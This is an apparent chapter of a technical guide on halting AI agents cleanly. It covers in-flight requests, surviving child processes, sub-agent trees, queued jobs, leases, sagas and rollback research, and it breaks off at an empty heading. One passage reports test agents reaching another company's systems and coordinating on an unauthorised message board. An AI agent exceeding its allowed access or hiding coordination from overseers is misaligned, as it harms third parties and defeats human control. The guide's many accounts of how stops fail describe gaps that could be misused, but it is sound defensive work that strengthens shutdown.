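Waiting for the calendar's reply lets the booking go through after the recruiter has pressed stop, which can look like a failure to obey. Dropping the connection might have stopped the booking, but not reliably, and the agent would not have learned whether it had.

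A rough comparison shows when that chance is worth taking. Let H be the harm done by the extra effect, p the probability that dropping the connection prevents it, and U the cost of finding out afterwards what happened. Assume that the request will succeed if left alone. Waiting then costs H, while dropping costs (1 − p) × H + U. Dropping is the better choice when

p × H > U

For no. 23, suppose that removing an unwanted panel takes the recruiter one minute, that dropping the connection works half the time, and that tracing the request afterwards takes five minutes. Dropping the connection would save the recruiter half a minute on average but require five minutes of tracing, so the harness should wait. If the request were a large payment to a fraudster, H would be much larger than U, and even a small chance of preventing the payment would justify dropping the connection at once. The harness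 should also lean towards dropping the connection when a rejection email is in flight, because the applicant can't unread it.

Where the protocol allows it, the harness should cancel the request and keep listening for a reply, which gets the benefit of p without most of U. The wait always needs a time limit, after which the harness stops waiting and records the outcome as unknown. Killing the process or cutting the network skips the wait. If five requests were in flight, a network cut could leave five outcomes to trace.

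### Done, not done and unknown

After a stop, each request the agent made or was about to make is done, not done or unknown. A request is done if the service has confirmed carrying it out. A reply that accepts a job for later confirms only the acceptance. A request is not done if the harness never sent it, if the service refused it, or if a check has shown that it had no effect and can no longer have one. Any other request is unknown.

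Software tends to label requests with unknown outcomes as something else. A timeout usually produces an error, which a person reading the log could easily take to mean that nothing happened. The Ruby toolkit's "cancelled" error and AgentScope's "interrupted" label can mislead in the same way. The harness should log the request as "unknown" and record the service, applicant, time and key so that someone can trace it.

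Someone then has to check whether the request went through. If the harness is still running and has read access, it can search the calendar itself. If IT has killed the harness or cut it off, a person has to check, and the company should decide in advance who that is. For no. 23, the recruiter can look for a panel in the calendar once the booking request has expired. Until she has looked, nobody should book another panel, because three interviewers may already have an appointment on Thursday that no applicant has been told about.

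## Programs, sub-agents and queued jobs that keep running

After tracing the booking for no. 23, the recruiter still has two pieces of pending work. The script is scoring nos. 34 to 40 on the company's machine, and the mail service is holding ten rejections until 18:00. Both can continue without the agent. A larger agent might also have handed parts of the job to other agents, which would keep making their own decisions.

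### Why a program outlives its parent

Each running program is a process, and the operating system gives it a number, the process ID. When an agent runs a script, its harness usually starts a shell, a program that launches other programs, and the shell starts the script. This makes the shell the parent process and the script its child.

Child processes keep running when their parent ends. On Linux, they pass to init, the first process on the machine, or to a nearer process set up to adopt them, according to Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)*. A harness that kills only the shell therefore leaves any script the shell started running, and may lose track of it.

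A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported closing the editor while several test runs started by the agent were still going. The tests kept running with init as their parent, used a lot of processor time, and did not appear in any editor window. This is one user's bug report, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, but the behavior is what one would expect from the Linux rules.

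Process groups solve part of the problem. A child process normally joins its parent's group, and one command can send a signal, a short notice from the operating system, to every process in the group. According to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, the command reports success if the signal reached at least one process, even if it missed others. A program can also leave the group by starting its own.

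Pressing Ctrl+C in a terminal sends a signal called SIGINT to the foreground group of processes. But the R Project's *(Not) interrupting background tasks with Ctrl+C* (2023) explains that a shell started by another program typically sets its background commands to ignore SIGINT, so they receive the signal and keep running. This lets someone using R, a language for statistics, interrupt one calculation without destroying the others, but it also means that Ctrl+C may not stop everything an agent has started.

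### Asking, waiting and forcing

SIGTERM is the gentler kill signal, and a program can respond to it by cleaning up or can ignore it. If the programmer hasn't specified a response, the process ends, according to the GNU free-software project's programming manual.

SIGKILL forces a program to stop, and GNU recommends it only as a last resort. If the scoring script received SIGTERM while writing the score for no. 36, it could finish the line and close the file, whereas SIGKILL might leave half a line.

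Most systems send both signals with a grace period in between. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, waits 30 seconds by default, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*. Any clean-up command the operator has set to run before shutdown counts toward those 30 seconds. A process that ignores SIGTERM can keep doing what the operator wanted to stop until the grace period ends, so the period shouldn't be much longer than the clean-up needs.

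### A stop that only the screen showed

*Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, published in August 2026 by ConnectOnion, a framework for building agents, describes a test in which a stop failed. An operator approved the command *sleep 120*, which waits for two minutes, and then pressed Stop. The browser promptly showed the command as interrupted, but a check of the machine found both the shell and its child process still running.

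The agent framework ConnectOnion runs its tools on separate threads within one process, and Python has no safe way to kill a thread. When someone presses Stop, the framework abandons the thread by revoking its permission to report results, ignoring anything that arrives late, and letting the agent continue. This kept late results out of the conversation, but the tool that ran shell commands couldn't detect that its permission had been revoked, so it kept waiting for its command to finish.

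In the fixed version, the tool starts the shell in a new session with its own process group, and keeps checking that it still has permission while it collects output. On a stop or a timeout, it sends SIGTERM to the whole group, waits briefly, and sends SIGKILL if the group is still running. The fix covers commands that run on a hosted server, but direct local calls keep the old behaviour.

The new test is as useful as the fix. It starts a real child process, records its process ID, sends the same interrupt as the Stop button, and then checks that the process no longer exists. The faulty version would have passed a test that looked only for the word "interrupted".

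On Linux, a program can make this check by sending signal 0, which reports whether a process or group exists without delivering anything to it. However, a process that has ended still counts as existing until its parent collects its exit status. The system also reuses process IDs, so an ID may later belong to an unrelated program. Anthropic fixed a bug of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. After a crash, an old lock file held a process ID that the system had since given to another process, and background agents never started again. A harness that kills processes by a saved ID could end the wrong program, so it should also record each process's start time.

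### Catching the strays

A container is a set of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. Stopping a container also stops programs that have left their process group. According to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, when the first process in the container ends, the system sends SIGKILL to all the others and lets no new ones start. Processes can't avoid this by moving to the enclosing set.

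Most programs that an agent starts get no warning before they are killed. When an operator stops a container, Docker, a common tool for running containers, sends SIGTERM to the container's main process and, after a grace period, forcibly kills it with SIGKILL. If the harness is that main process and doesn't pass SIGTERM on to a script the agent started, the script gets no signal before SIGKILL.

Linux can also track processes in control groups, which child processes can't leave just by changing their process group. systemd, the program that starts and stops services on many Linux machines, kills everything in a service's control group by default. It can be set to kill only the main process, but its manual advises against this because other processes may keep running while the service counts as stopped. Brauner (2021) wrote a patch that lets an operator kill a control group and every group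 below it with a single write to a file. The patch also handles processes that start during the kill, which a tool killing processes from a list might miss.

A company that runs each agent in its own container can be fairly sure that killing the container will end all the agent's local programs, but anything the agent started elsewhere may keep running. If the agent logged in to a second server and ran a script there, killing the container would close the connection but might leave the script running.

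Some products deliberately leave programs running when the agent is interrupted. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents one call that interrupts Codex's current turn and a separate, experimental one that stops its background terminals. OpenAI's *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop* describes changing the interrupt so that background programs keep running. This makes sense for a programmer who wants to redirect the agent without shutting down a test server. But an overseer who has seen the agent doing harm needs one control that stops both the current turn and the background programs.

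### Stopping a tree of agents

An agent's sub-agents may create their own sub-agents, forming a tree, and the order in which an operator stops them matters. If the operator kills a sub-agent first, its parent may treat the loss as a failure and start a replacement. If the operator kills the parent first, the only list of its sub-agents may be lost.

A better procedure has four steps:

1. Forbid every agent to create new ones.
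2. Pass the stop order down the tree.
3. Have each agent stop its own work, wait for its sub-agents to confirm that they have stopped, and report upwards. A time limit keeps one silent sub-agent from holding up the rest.
4. End the root last, once it has listed the sub-agents that did not confirm.

Passing the order from agent to agent is still fragile. Suppose each agent has three sub-agents, down to three levels below the root. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each handover of the order works 99% of the time, an agent at level *d* receives it with probability 0.99 to the power *d*. The expected number of agents that miss the order is

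3 × (1 − 0.99) + 9 × (1 − 0.99²) + 27 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 1.0

So on average one agent in the tree keeps running, even though each handover is 99% reliable. It is better if the operator can also stop every agent directly, for example with a central flag that every harness checks or a single gateway through which all agents reach the model.

Existing controls are often built for a person working at a keyboard. In GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, pressing Esc twice while the agent is working cancels any running shell command. If there is none, it stops the current response, and if there is no response to stop either, it stops the background agents. Ctrl+C removes the user's queued prompts one press at a time before it cancels anything, so with three prompts waiting, the fourth press ends the current operation. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code session started from the window that lists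 a user's agents keeps running after the user closes that window. These behaviors are convenient for programming, but somebody in a hurry could easily think that everything had stopped.

A list of parents and children may also not show all the agents that are working together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal cyber-security tests reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports on an investigation by METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had meant roughly 1,200 agents to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

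A stop that followed official lines of delegation would have missed those links. Stopping the 700 would also have left some 500 other agents with access to the board, where a stopped agent's messages might still prompt one of them to act. An operator has to stop all the agents in such a group that could have communicated, and close or freeze whatever they shared. The operator also has to know that the agents are the cause. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier.

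### Sub-agents on another company's servers

The company can't send SIGKILL to an agent on another company's machine. It can revoke any credentials it lent, ignore the results, and ask the other company to stop the task.

The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents built by different organisations, gives each delegated task an identifier and a method for cancelling it. The remote agent should try to stop the task, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The agent may return an error if the task has finished or can't be cancelled at that stage. A successful cancellation puts the task in a "canceled" state, which the company that delegated the task can look up later.

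That state describes the task as the other company's software records it. It doesn't show whether the remote agent has started programs, queued emails or delegated to a third company. ConnectOnion's screen had also shown a command as stopped. Before delegating work to another company's agent, a company should ask whether cancellation also reaches any further agents and what evidence the other company will return.

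### Accepted for later

Much pending work has no running program behind it. A web service can acknowledge such work with the reply "202 Accepted", which under the HTTP standard does not guarantee that the service will ever act on the request.

tianpan.co describes a user who stops an agent just as an outside workflow service has sent it a 202 with a run ID. The agent closes cleanly, and another machine picks up the job minutes later. If the service lets callers delete a job by its ID, the harness can withdraw it before then, provided that, as with a task handle, it kept the ID.

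Timers are similar, except that the delay is deliberate. The ten rejections are waiting on a timer. A one-time timer causes at most one batch of effects, but a task that an agent schedules for every weekday morning repeats until somebody removes it.

With a webhook, one service calls an address belonging to another when an event happens, rather than at a set time. If the recruitment agent had asked the mail service to call its harness whenever an applicant replied, a reply the next day could start a new run of the agent. No process would be running overnight, so a search for processes would not reveal the webhook. To prevent the new run, the company has to remove the webhook or make the address refuse calls.

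### Systems built to survive crashes

An automatic recovery system can restart an agent that an operator has killed, because it may not distinguish a deliberate kill from a crash.

Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, as relatively ephemeral. An operator typically sets how many copies of a program should exist, and Kubernetes replaces any that disappear. In that setup, Kubernetes would replace the recruitment agent's pod if the operator deleted it, so the operator has to set the number of copies to zero to stop the agent.

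Many job queues assign a job to a worker program for a limited time. If the worker doesn't confirm in time that it has finished, the queue makes the job available to another worker. If an operator kills a worker after it has sent an email but before it has confirmed the job, the next worker may send the email again, which is worse than if the operator had left the first worker alone. The operator should pause the queue first, then stop the workers, then remove the jobs.

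Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list a fix for a bug in background sessions. If a user pressed Esc to cancel a turn and the software later restarted the session after a stall, the cancelled turn ran again. To prevent this, the software has to record the stop somewhere that survives a restart, and the recovery code has to read that record before it resumes anything.

Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, records each step of a job in a history. If the machine running the job dies, another machine replays the history and continues. Killing the machine only moves the job, so an operator has to stop it through Temporal, whose documentation distinguishes two ways:

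| | Cancelling | Terminating |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Temporal records a request and passes it to the job's code | Temporal closes the job at once |
| Can the job's code clean up? | Yes | No |
| Can the job's code ignore it? | Yes | No |
| In the example | The job could withdraw the ten emails, then end | The job ends and the emails stay in the mail queue |

Neither cancelling nor terminating a job forcibly stops a step already running on a worker machine. The step is notified when it next reports its progress to Temporal, and a step that never reports can run to its end. Terminating a job also terminates any child jobs by default, though a developer can choose to let them continue. This default is right for sub-agents, because a child left running has no parent to report to.

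Cancelling with a time limit is the right response to the faulty scoring. An intruder requires immediate termination, and someone then has to withdraw the emails by hand.

### Keeping a register

Nobody can cancel work they don't know about, so the harness should keep a register of everything it starts. Each entry needs to say where the work is, how to end it and how to check that it has ended. For the recruitment agent, two entries might look like this:

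| Work | Where it is | Identifier | How to end it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring script | The company's server | Process group and start time | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after 10 seconds | No live process remains in the group |
| Ten rejection emails, due 18:00 | The mail service | Ten message IDs | Cancel each message | None of the ten is still in the queue, or in the sent folder |

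Codex already has a small register of background terminals. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes a */ps* command that lists them, with each one's command and latest lines of output, and a */stop* command that ends them all for the current session. The list doesn't include jobs that those programs have submitted to other services.

As with the record of tool calls, the harness should write each entry before the work starts, somewhere that survives a kill, and add the identifier when it gets one. A copy outside the agent's control is safer, because the agent could otherwise damage the register by mistake. Such damage does happen, as another fix in Anthropic's release notes shows. Before the fix, temporary corruption of a list of background agents could permanently disable the clean-up of orphans.

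### Leases

A register helps only if somebody acts on it. A lease is a permission that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it, so work ends even if nobody acts on the register and no stop order reaches the program.

Suppose the scoring script holds a 60-second lease and checks it before scoring each applicant, which takes 20 seconds. If the renewals stop, the script can start its last applicant just before the lease expires. It will finish no later than 80 seconds after the last renewal:

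longest run after the last renewal = length of the lease + longest time between checks

A script that renews its own lease can run indefinitely. If the harness renews the lease instead, killing the harness also stops the script once the lease expires, even if the script is on another machine.

Short leases stop work sooner, but they also stop healthy work when a network fault delays a renewal. The consequences depend on the job. If the ten rejections needed a valid lease at 18:00 and the harness crashed at 17:55, some applicants would hear a day late. A hospital that let its medicine orders lapse in the same way could harm patients.

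### Letting the receiver refuse

The script can still write after its lease expires. It could check the lease, find it valid, and then freeze because the machine is overloaded. When it resumes two minutes later, the lease has expired, but the script has already passed the check and goes ahead with the write.

Only the system that receives the write can close this gap. Suppose the company numbers each run of the agent, this one is run 7, and every write includes its run number as a token. To stop the run, the company sets the applicant database to reject any write numbered below 8. When the late write arrives with a 7, the database rejects it. The database has to check the number at the moment it saves the change, since an earlier check would reopen the gap.

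The same idea works for queued jobs if the service checks the token when it runs the job. tianpan.co suggests a similar approach, in which the receiving server looks up a cancellation token before it commits each change.

Few outside mail services are likely to check a company's private run numbers, so the company could hold scheduled emails in its own outbox and pass them to the mail service only when they are due. At 18:00 the outbox would check run 7's status, find that it had been stopped, and send nothing. This is probably the easiest of these remedies for a company that already relies on another firm's mail service, because the decision to send stays on its own machines until the last moment.

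### The script and the ten emails

Suppose the recruiter pressed stop at 17:20, and the company has a register but no outbox of its own. The emails can do more harm than the script, but there are 40 minutes left to stop them, while the script is writing bad scores now. Two people can deal with both at once.

Someone in IT first makes sure that nothing will restart the agent or the script. They then send SIGTERM to the script's process group, wait ten seconds, send SIGKILL if any process is still running, and check that no live process remains. Any scores the script has already written for nos. 34 to 40 stay in the records. These scores aren't pending work, but another program or a colleague might rely on them, so the recruiter marks them as invalid.

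Meanwhile, the recruiter uses her own access to cancel the ten emails by their message IDs. The mail service may accept a cancellation without carrying it out, so she then rechecks the queue and checks the sent folder. If the service can't cancel individual messages, an administrator may be able to suspend outgoing mail from the agent's account. Held messages can still go out when the administrator lifts the suspension, so someone has to delete them first.

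If all ten emails are gone from the queue and none has been sent, none will go out at 18:00. Once she has also settled the booking for no. 23, and provided the register was complete, the run is quiescent, meaning it has no pending work left anywhere. No. 22 will still have an interview panel in the calendar and a record marked "under review".

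## Half-finished transactions: undoing, completing and resuming

When the recruiter stopped the agent, it had booked an interview panel for applicant no. 22 but had not yet changed the applicant's record from "under review" to "interview". Either cancelling the panel or updating the record would make the calendar and the record agree again. Database engineers have dealt with this kind of choice since the 1970s, and several research groups have recently adapted their methods to agents.

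### What a database guarantees

ACID stands for the four guarantees of a database transaction. The transaction is atomic (all or nothing), consistent (it leaves the data obeying the database's rules), isolated (other users don't see it half done) and durable (a crash can't erase it once it is committed, or made permanent).

To provide these guarantees, the database typically writes each change to a log before it alters the stored data. After a crash, it reads the log, repeats any committed changes that are missing from the data, and undoes any changes from transactions that never committed.

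The calendar belongs to another service, so the applicant database has no log entry for the booking and can't reverse it. If the panels and the applicant records were in one database, a developer could have put both changes for no. 22 into one transaction. The database would then have removed the panel automatically if the agent stopped between the two changes.

Putting the calendar request inside a database transaction doesn't prevent a mismatch. If the harness opens a transaction, changes the record, books the panel and stops before it commits, the database restores "under review" but the panel stays in the calendar, which is the same mismatch as before. Committing the record first can leave a different mismatch. If the harness then stops before it calls the calendar, the record shows an interview that nobody has arranged.

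### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit is a protocol that extends the all-or-nothing guarantee to several systems. One program, the coordinator, runs it:

1. The coordinator asks every participating system to prepare. Each one checks that it can make its change, saves the change where a crash won't erase it, locks the data involved and votes yes. A system that can't do this votes no.
2. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its own log and tells all the participants to commit. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

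A participant that hasn't voted can still abort on its own. Once it has voted yes, it must accept whichever decision the coordinator makes. If the coordinator fails before the participant receives that decision, the participant is in doubt. It can't safely commit, because another participant may have voted no, or abort, because the coordinator may already have told another participant to commit. Unless it can learn the decision from another participant, it has to keep its locks until the coordinator recovers or a person decides manually. For no. 22, three interviewers' Thursday 10:00 slots might be neither free nor booked.

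An agent's harness would therefore make a bad coordinator, since killing the harness is a common way to stop an agent. A company that uses the protocol should run the coordinator as a separate service.

Most companies won't reach that point, because few outside services let a customer's program lock their data until it commits or rolls back. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that long transactions can also cause severe slowdowns or force one rollback after another. An agent that took 40 minutes over its task could hold its locks for 40 minutes.

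### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a way to avoid long locks in *Sagas* (1987). A saga splits a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits by itself, so the job holds no locks between steps. Each step also has a compensation, C1, C2, …, Cn, which is a new action that offsets it. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

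T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Otherwise it runs all the steps from T1 to Tn. (The 1987 paper needs no Cn, because the job is over once Tn commits. The recruiter does need one, since she may want to reverse some of the cases that the agent had finished.)

Steps are undone in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a candidate file and then stores a booking number in it, deleting the file first would lose the number needed to cancel the booking.

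A compensation doesn't undo everything that followed from the original step. Cancelling a panel clears the calendar, but an interviewer may already have moved another meeting to make room for it. A saga also lacks isolation, so other people and programs can see and use each step's result before the job ends. Perera and colleagues point out that when an agent fails, other agents may already have used data it produced, which may make their work invalid too.

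### No. 22, backwards and forwards

The agent's work on no. 22 is a saga with two steps, and the stop came between them.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: book the panel | C1: cancel the panel |
| 2 | T2: set the record to "interview" | C2: set the record back to "under review" |

To go back, the recruiter runs C1. She cancels the booking and checks that it has gone from the calendar. The record already says "under review", so she leaves it alone.

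To go forward, she runs T2, a single write that is safe to repeat. It needs no new decision from the model, which had already chosen to interview no. 22. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow a system to continue from its last saved point, and a system that always does so needs no compensations.

If IT had stopped the agent to restart a server, finishing would clearly be better, since cancelling the panel would only mean booking it again later. But the recruiter stopped it because the scoring was faulty. Updating the record would make the two systems agree on a decision she has no reason to trust. Cancelling the panel would assume the decision was wrong, which she doesn't know.

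If the interview is a few days away, her better option is to keep the panel, mark the record "on hold, panel booked, score under review", and read the application herself, which was never part of the agent's plan. The record is then accurate, and she can still go ahead with the interview or cancel it. If she cancels too late, the three interviewers won't be able to use the hour for something else.

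For longer jobs, the number of steps also matters. Suppose an agent is interrupted after nine steps of a ten-step job, and every action in either direction succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. Finishing takes one action and works 99% of the time. Undoing takes nine actions, which all succeed only about 91% of the time (0.99⁹). If the agent is interrupted after the first step instead, undoing works 99% of the time and finishing about 91%.

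Finishing also becomes safer once the agent has taken a step that it can't compensate for, because it can no longer undo the whole task. A developer should put such a step as late as possible and follow it only with steps that the harness can repeat until they succeed. For example, an agent that emails invitations to successful applicants should book the panel first.

After a forced kill, a separate program or a person has to compensate for the completed steps or finish the remaining ones, using the record of the agent's tool calls.

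### Holding effects back

An agent needs fewer compensations if its actions take effect only at the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between the harness and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. Cordon makes changes to local files in a private copy that only the agent can read, and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of it together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

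Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and block it before it is sent.

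Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. Without protection, the agent caused the forbidden effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods, such as sandboxes and filters on the agent's output, prevented 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon prevented all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks.

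A separate rollback test ran 15 trials across five scripted failures, with no model calls. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no stray changes in the files, and the task could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the 15 checks. A more thorough Git clean-up passed 12 and failed where a script had changed file permissions.

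Cordon's rollback is fast because it mostly discards changes that it never applied to the real files. If the recruitment agent had run its whole batch under Cordon, the rejections and bookings would still have been in the outbox when it was stopped, and the company could have discarded them all.

But some effects can't be delayed. The calendar can confirm a panel only by booking it, and another team might take the slot while the request sits in the outbox. The company could commit after each applicant instead of at the end of the batch, but a stop would then leave more finished cases to undo. Cordon also can't detect the effects of tools that bypass it, and its checks take time. When the tests included approvals, tasks took about 22% longer on average. They took 7.5% less time when Cordon rejected every risky action, which ended some tasks early.

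Cordon has explicit rules for a task whose process dies partway through:

| State of the task at the crash | What Cordon does afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that anything ran | Aborts the task |
| Running tools, with some results recorded | Leaves it to a person, since it can't tell how far a command got |
| Undergoing the final check | Runs the check again |
| About to commit | Finishes if the saved files still match the plan, and otherwise rolls back |
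| An outward action still in the outbox | Keeps it waiting |
| An outward action already sent | Doesn't repeat it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

These rules cover crashes, but killing the process may not stop a task permanently. If an operator kills it during the final check, Cordon will rerun the check after a restart, and the task may pass and commit. The operator should therefore also abort the transaction, which cancels whatever is still in the outbox.

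### Undoing steps that have already happened

RAC lets effects happen at once and undoes them if the task fails. Perera and colleagues designed it as an addition to existing agent frameworks, so that developers don't have to rewrite their agents. It works like this:

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes an entry marked "pending" in a lasting log. It adds the result when the call returns.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries again when the fault looks temporary. It then asks a language model to suggest another tool.
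3. If neither works, RAC reads the log and runs a compensation for each completed call, starting with the steps that depend on others.
4. It adds a summary of the rollback to the agent's conversation, so that the model's next decision takes the cancellations into account.

To undo an action, RAC needs to identify the tool that reverses it. A developer can list the pairs, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or a tool's maker can name its counterpart in the tool's Model Context Protocol description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find the counterpart. The model can also identify which earlier result the cancellation needs, such as a confirmation number.

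If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, arguing that raising an error for every tool without a compensation would interfere with harmless actions that can't be undone, such as printing text.

This is the wrong default for a safe halt. If the recruitment agent's mail tool had no "unsend", RAC would treat the 14 rejections as harmless, and its rollback could finish without an error even though 14 people had been wrongly turned down. A stop procedure should instead list every completed call it can't reverse, except calls to tools that a developer has marked as read-only.

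If a compensation fails, the published algorithm ends the rollback and reports an error, so the steps RAC has not yet reached stay in place. Because RAC starts a rollback in response to a failure, an operator who wants one after a stop would have to trigger it.

### How well RAC undoes things

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent built in the LangGraph framework, with the same agent given instructions on how to recover, and with SagaLLM. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga idea to groups of agents. A language model plans the workflow in advance, with a compensation for each operation, and the system runs the compensations in reverse order if the work fails. Perera and colleagues couldn't run the published code without modifying it, so their results for SagaLLM may not match those of the original.

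On telecom tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, SagaLLM succeeded 100% of the time, RAC 99% and the plain agent 45%. An agent can also succeed by handing a problem to a human without leaving side effects. RAC fully completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%, but RAC used about 176,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

The researchers then added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the first, machines in a scheduling task break down temporarily. In the second, the breakdown is permanent, so the agent has to give up cleanly. In the third, an agent books flights for three people, but the last booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. Each system attempted each problem three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

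| Problem and model | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Temporary breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third flight fails, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
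| Third flight fails, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC did at least as well as the others on every row, although three attempts are very few. The flight problem is the most similar to an interruption mid-task, because the agent has to reverse steps that worked. Every system failed this problem with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations caused results to fall with GPT-5.4 on some problems.

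RAC used a language model to find the compensations in most of these runs. The researchers also tested compensations listed by hand, but reported no result with them for the flight problem. A hand-written list might have fixed it, and a company that depends on rollback should write one anyway.

Automatic rollback can also take far more actions than it needs to. With its limits removed, SagaLLM responded to the permanent breakdown with ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but a real booking service would have received thousands of pointless cancellations. Any automatic rollback needs a limit on how many actions it may take.

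### A compensation has to exist and work

Other systems combine the same ideas. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen, Vaswani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves local state between tool calls and uses compensation to reverse changes on remote services. State management added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration. STRATUS, described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), divides repair work into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each one. An "undo agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them depending on a severity score. The control layer in Tallam's five-plane architecture can also roll back actions.

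In each design, rolling back an action at another company's service eventually requires sending that service a request. Wang and colleagues state that Planarian assumes compensations exist and succeed, and the other designs rely on the same assumption wherever an effect has already left the company. A cancellation can fail because the deadline has passed, the service is down or the booking number is missing. It can also fail because the stop revoked the agent's credentials, so the recovery program needs its own, preferably limited to cancellations.

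Before the agent acts, Kang and colleagues' POLAR system checks whether the action can be undone. A person classifies each tool in advance by whether its action has an exact inverse, can be reversed only while a condition holds, can be compensated for at a loss such as a cancellation fee, or is irreversible. POLAR then looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call and scores the call by the weakest step in that sequence, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. In the tests, it blocked calls that scored below 0.80.

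This raised average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but five did worse on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. Kang and colleagues also caution that a planned undo sequence doesn't prove that recovery will succeed. For a halt, the main benefit would be a list of how to reverse each step, made before the agent took any of them.

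### What a checkpoint leaves out

A stopped agent may later continue from a checkpoint, a saved record of its state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that they fall into three groups by what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's conversation and progress. Hermes and Cline, two agents that work on files, save mainly the files. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud machines, saves the whole machine, including its memory and running programs.

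A bigger checkpoint isn't always safer. If the recruitment agent ran on such a machine, restoring a snapshot taken before the stop could bring back the scoring script that IT had killed.

None of these checkpoints includes the outside world. After a restore, the agent's memory dates from the checkpoint, but the calendar and mailboxes keep any changes made since. Suppose the harness saved a checkpoint just before the agent booked the panel for no. 22. The resumed agent would have no record of the booking and would probably try to make it again. LangGraph, for example, reruns every step after the chosen checkpoint, including the tool calls.

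Restoring an agent's state can also bring back the original mistake. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed agent runs, and reported no human check of its judgements. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it found the fault in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Almost none of the runs changed anything in a shared or outside system, so the figures leave out the effects that are hardest to reverse.

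### Paying twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and pays. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's faulty reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the payment, so the agent pays again, this time with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

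A restored agent, like one retrying a lost request, may write the request again instead of resending the original. The bank's protection against duplicates then fails if the text differs, which can happen even when developers turn off deliberate randomness in the model's output, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of repeated or stale tool effects in all of them. They concluded that none guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once.

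Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back permissions it has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment it got the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded both times when the simulated service checked only that the token was genuine, but failed every time when the service kept a list of used tokens.

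Their proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, would log every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded answer and the call would not run again. If the recipient or the amount had changed, ACRFence would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues hadn't yet built it, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled.

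### Five ways to resume badly

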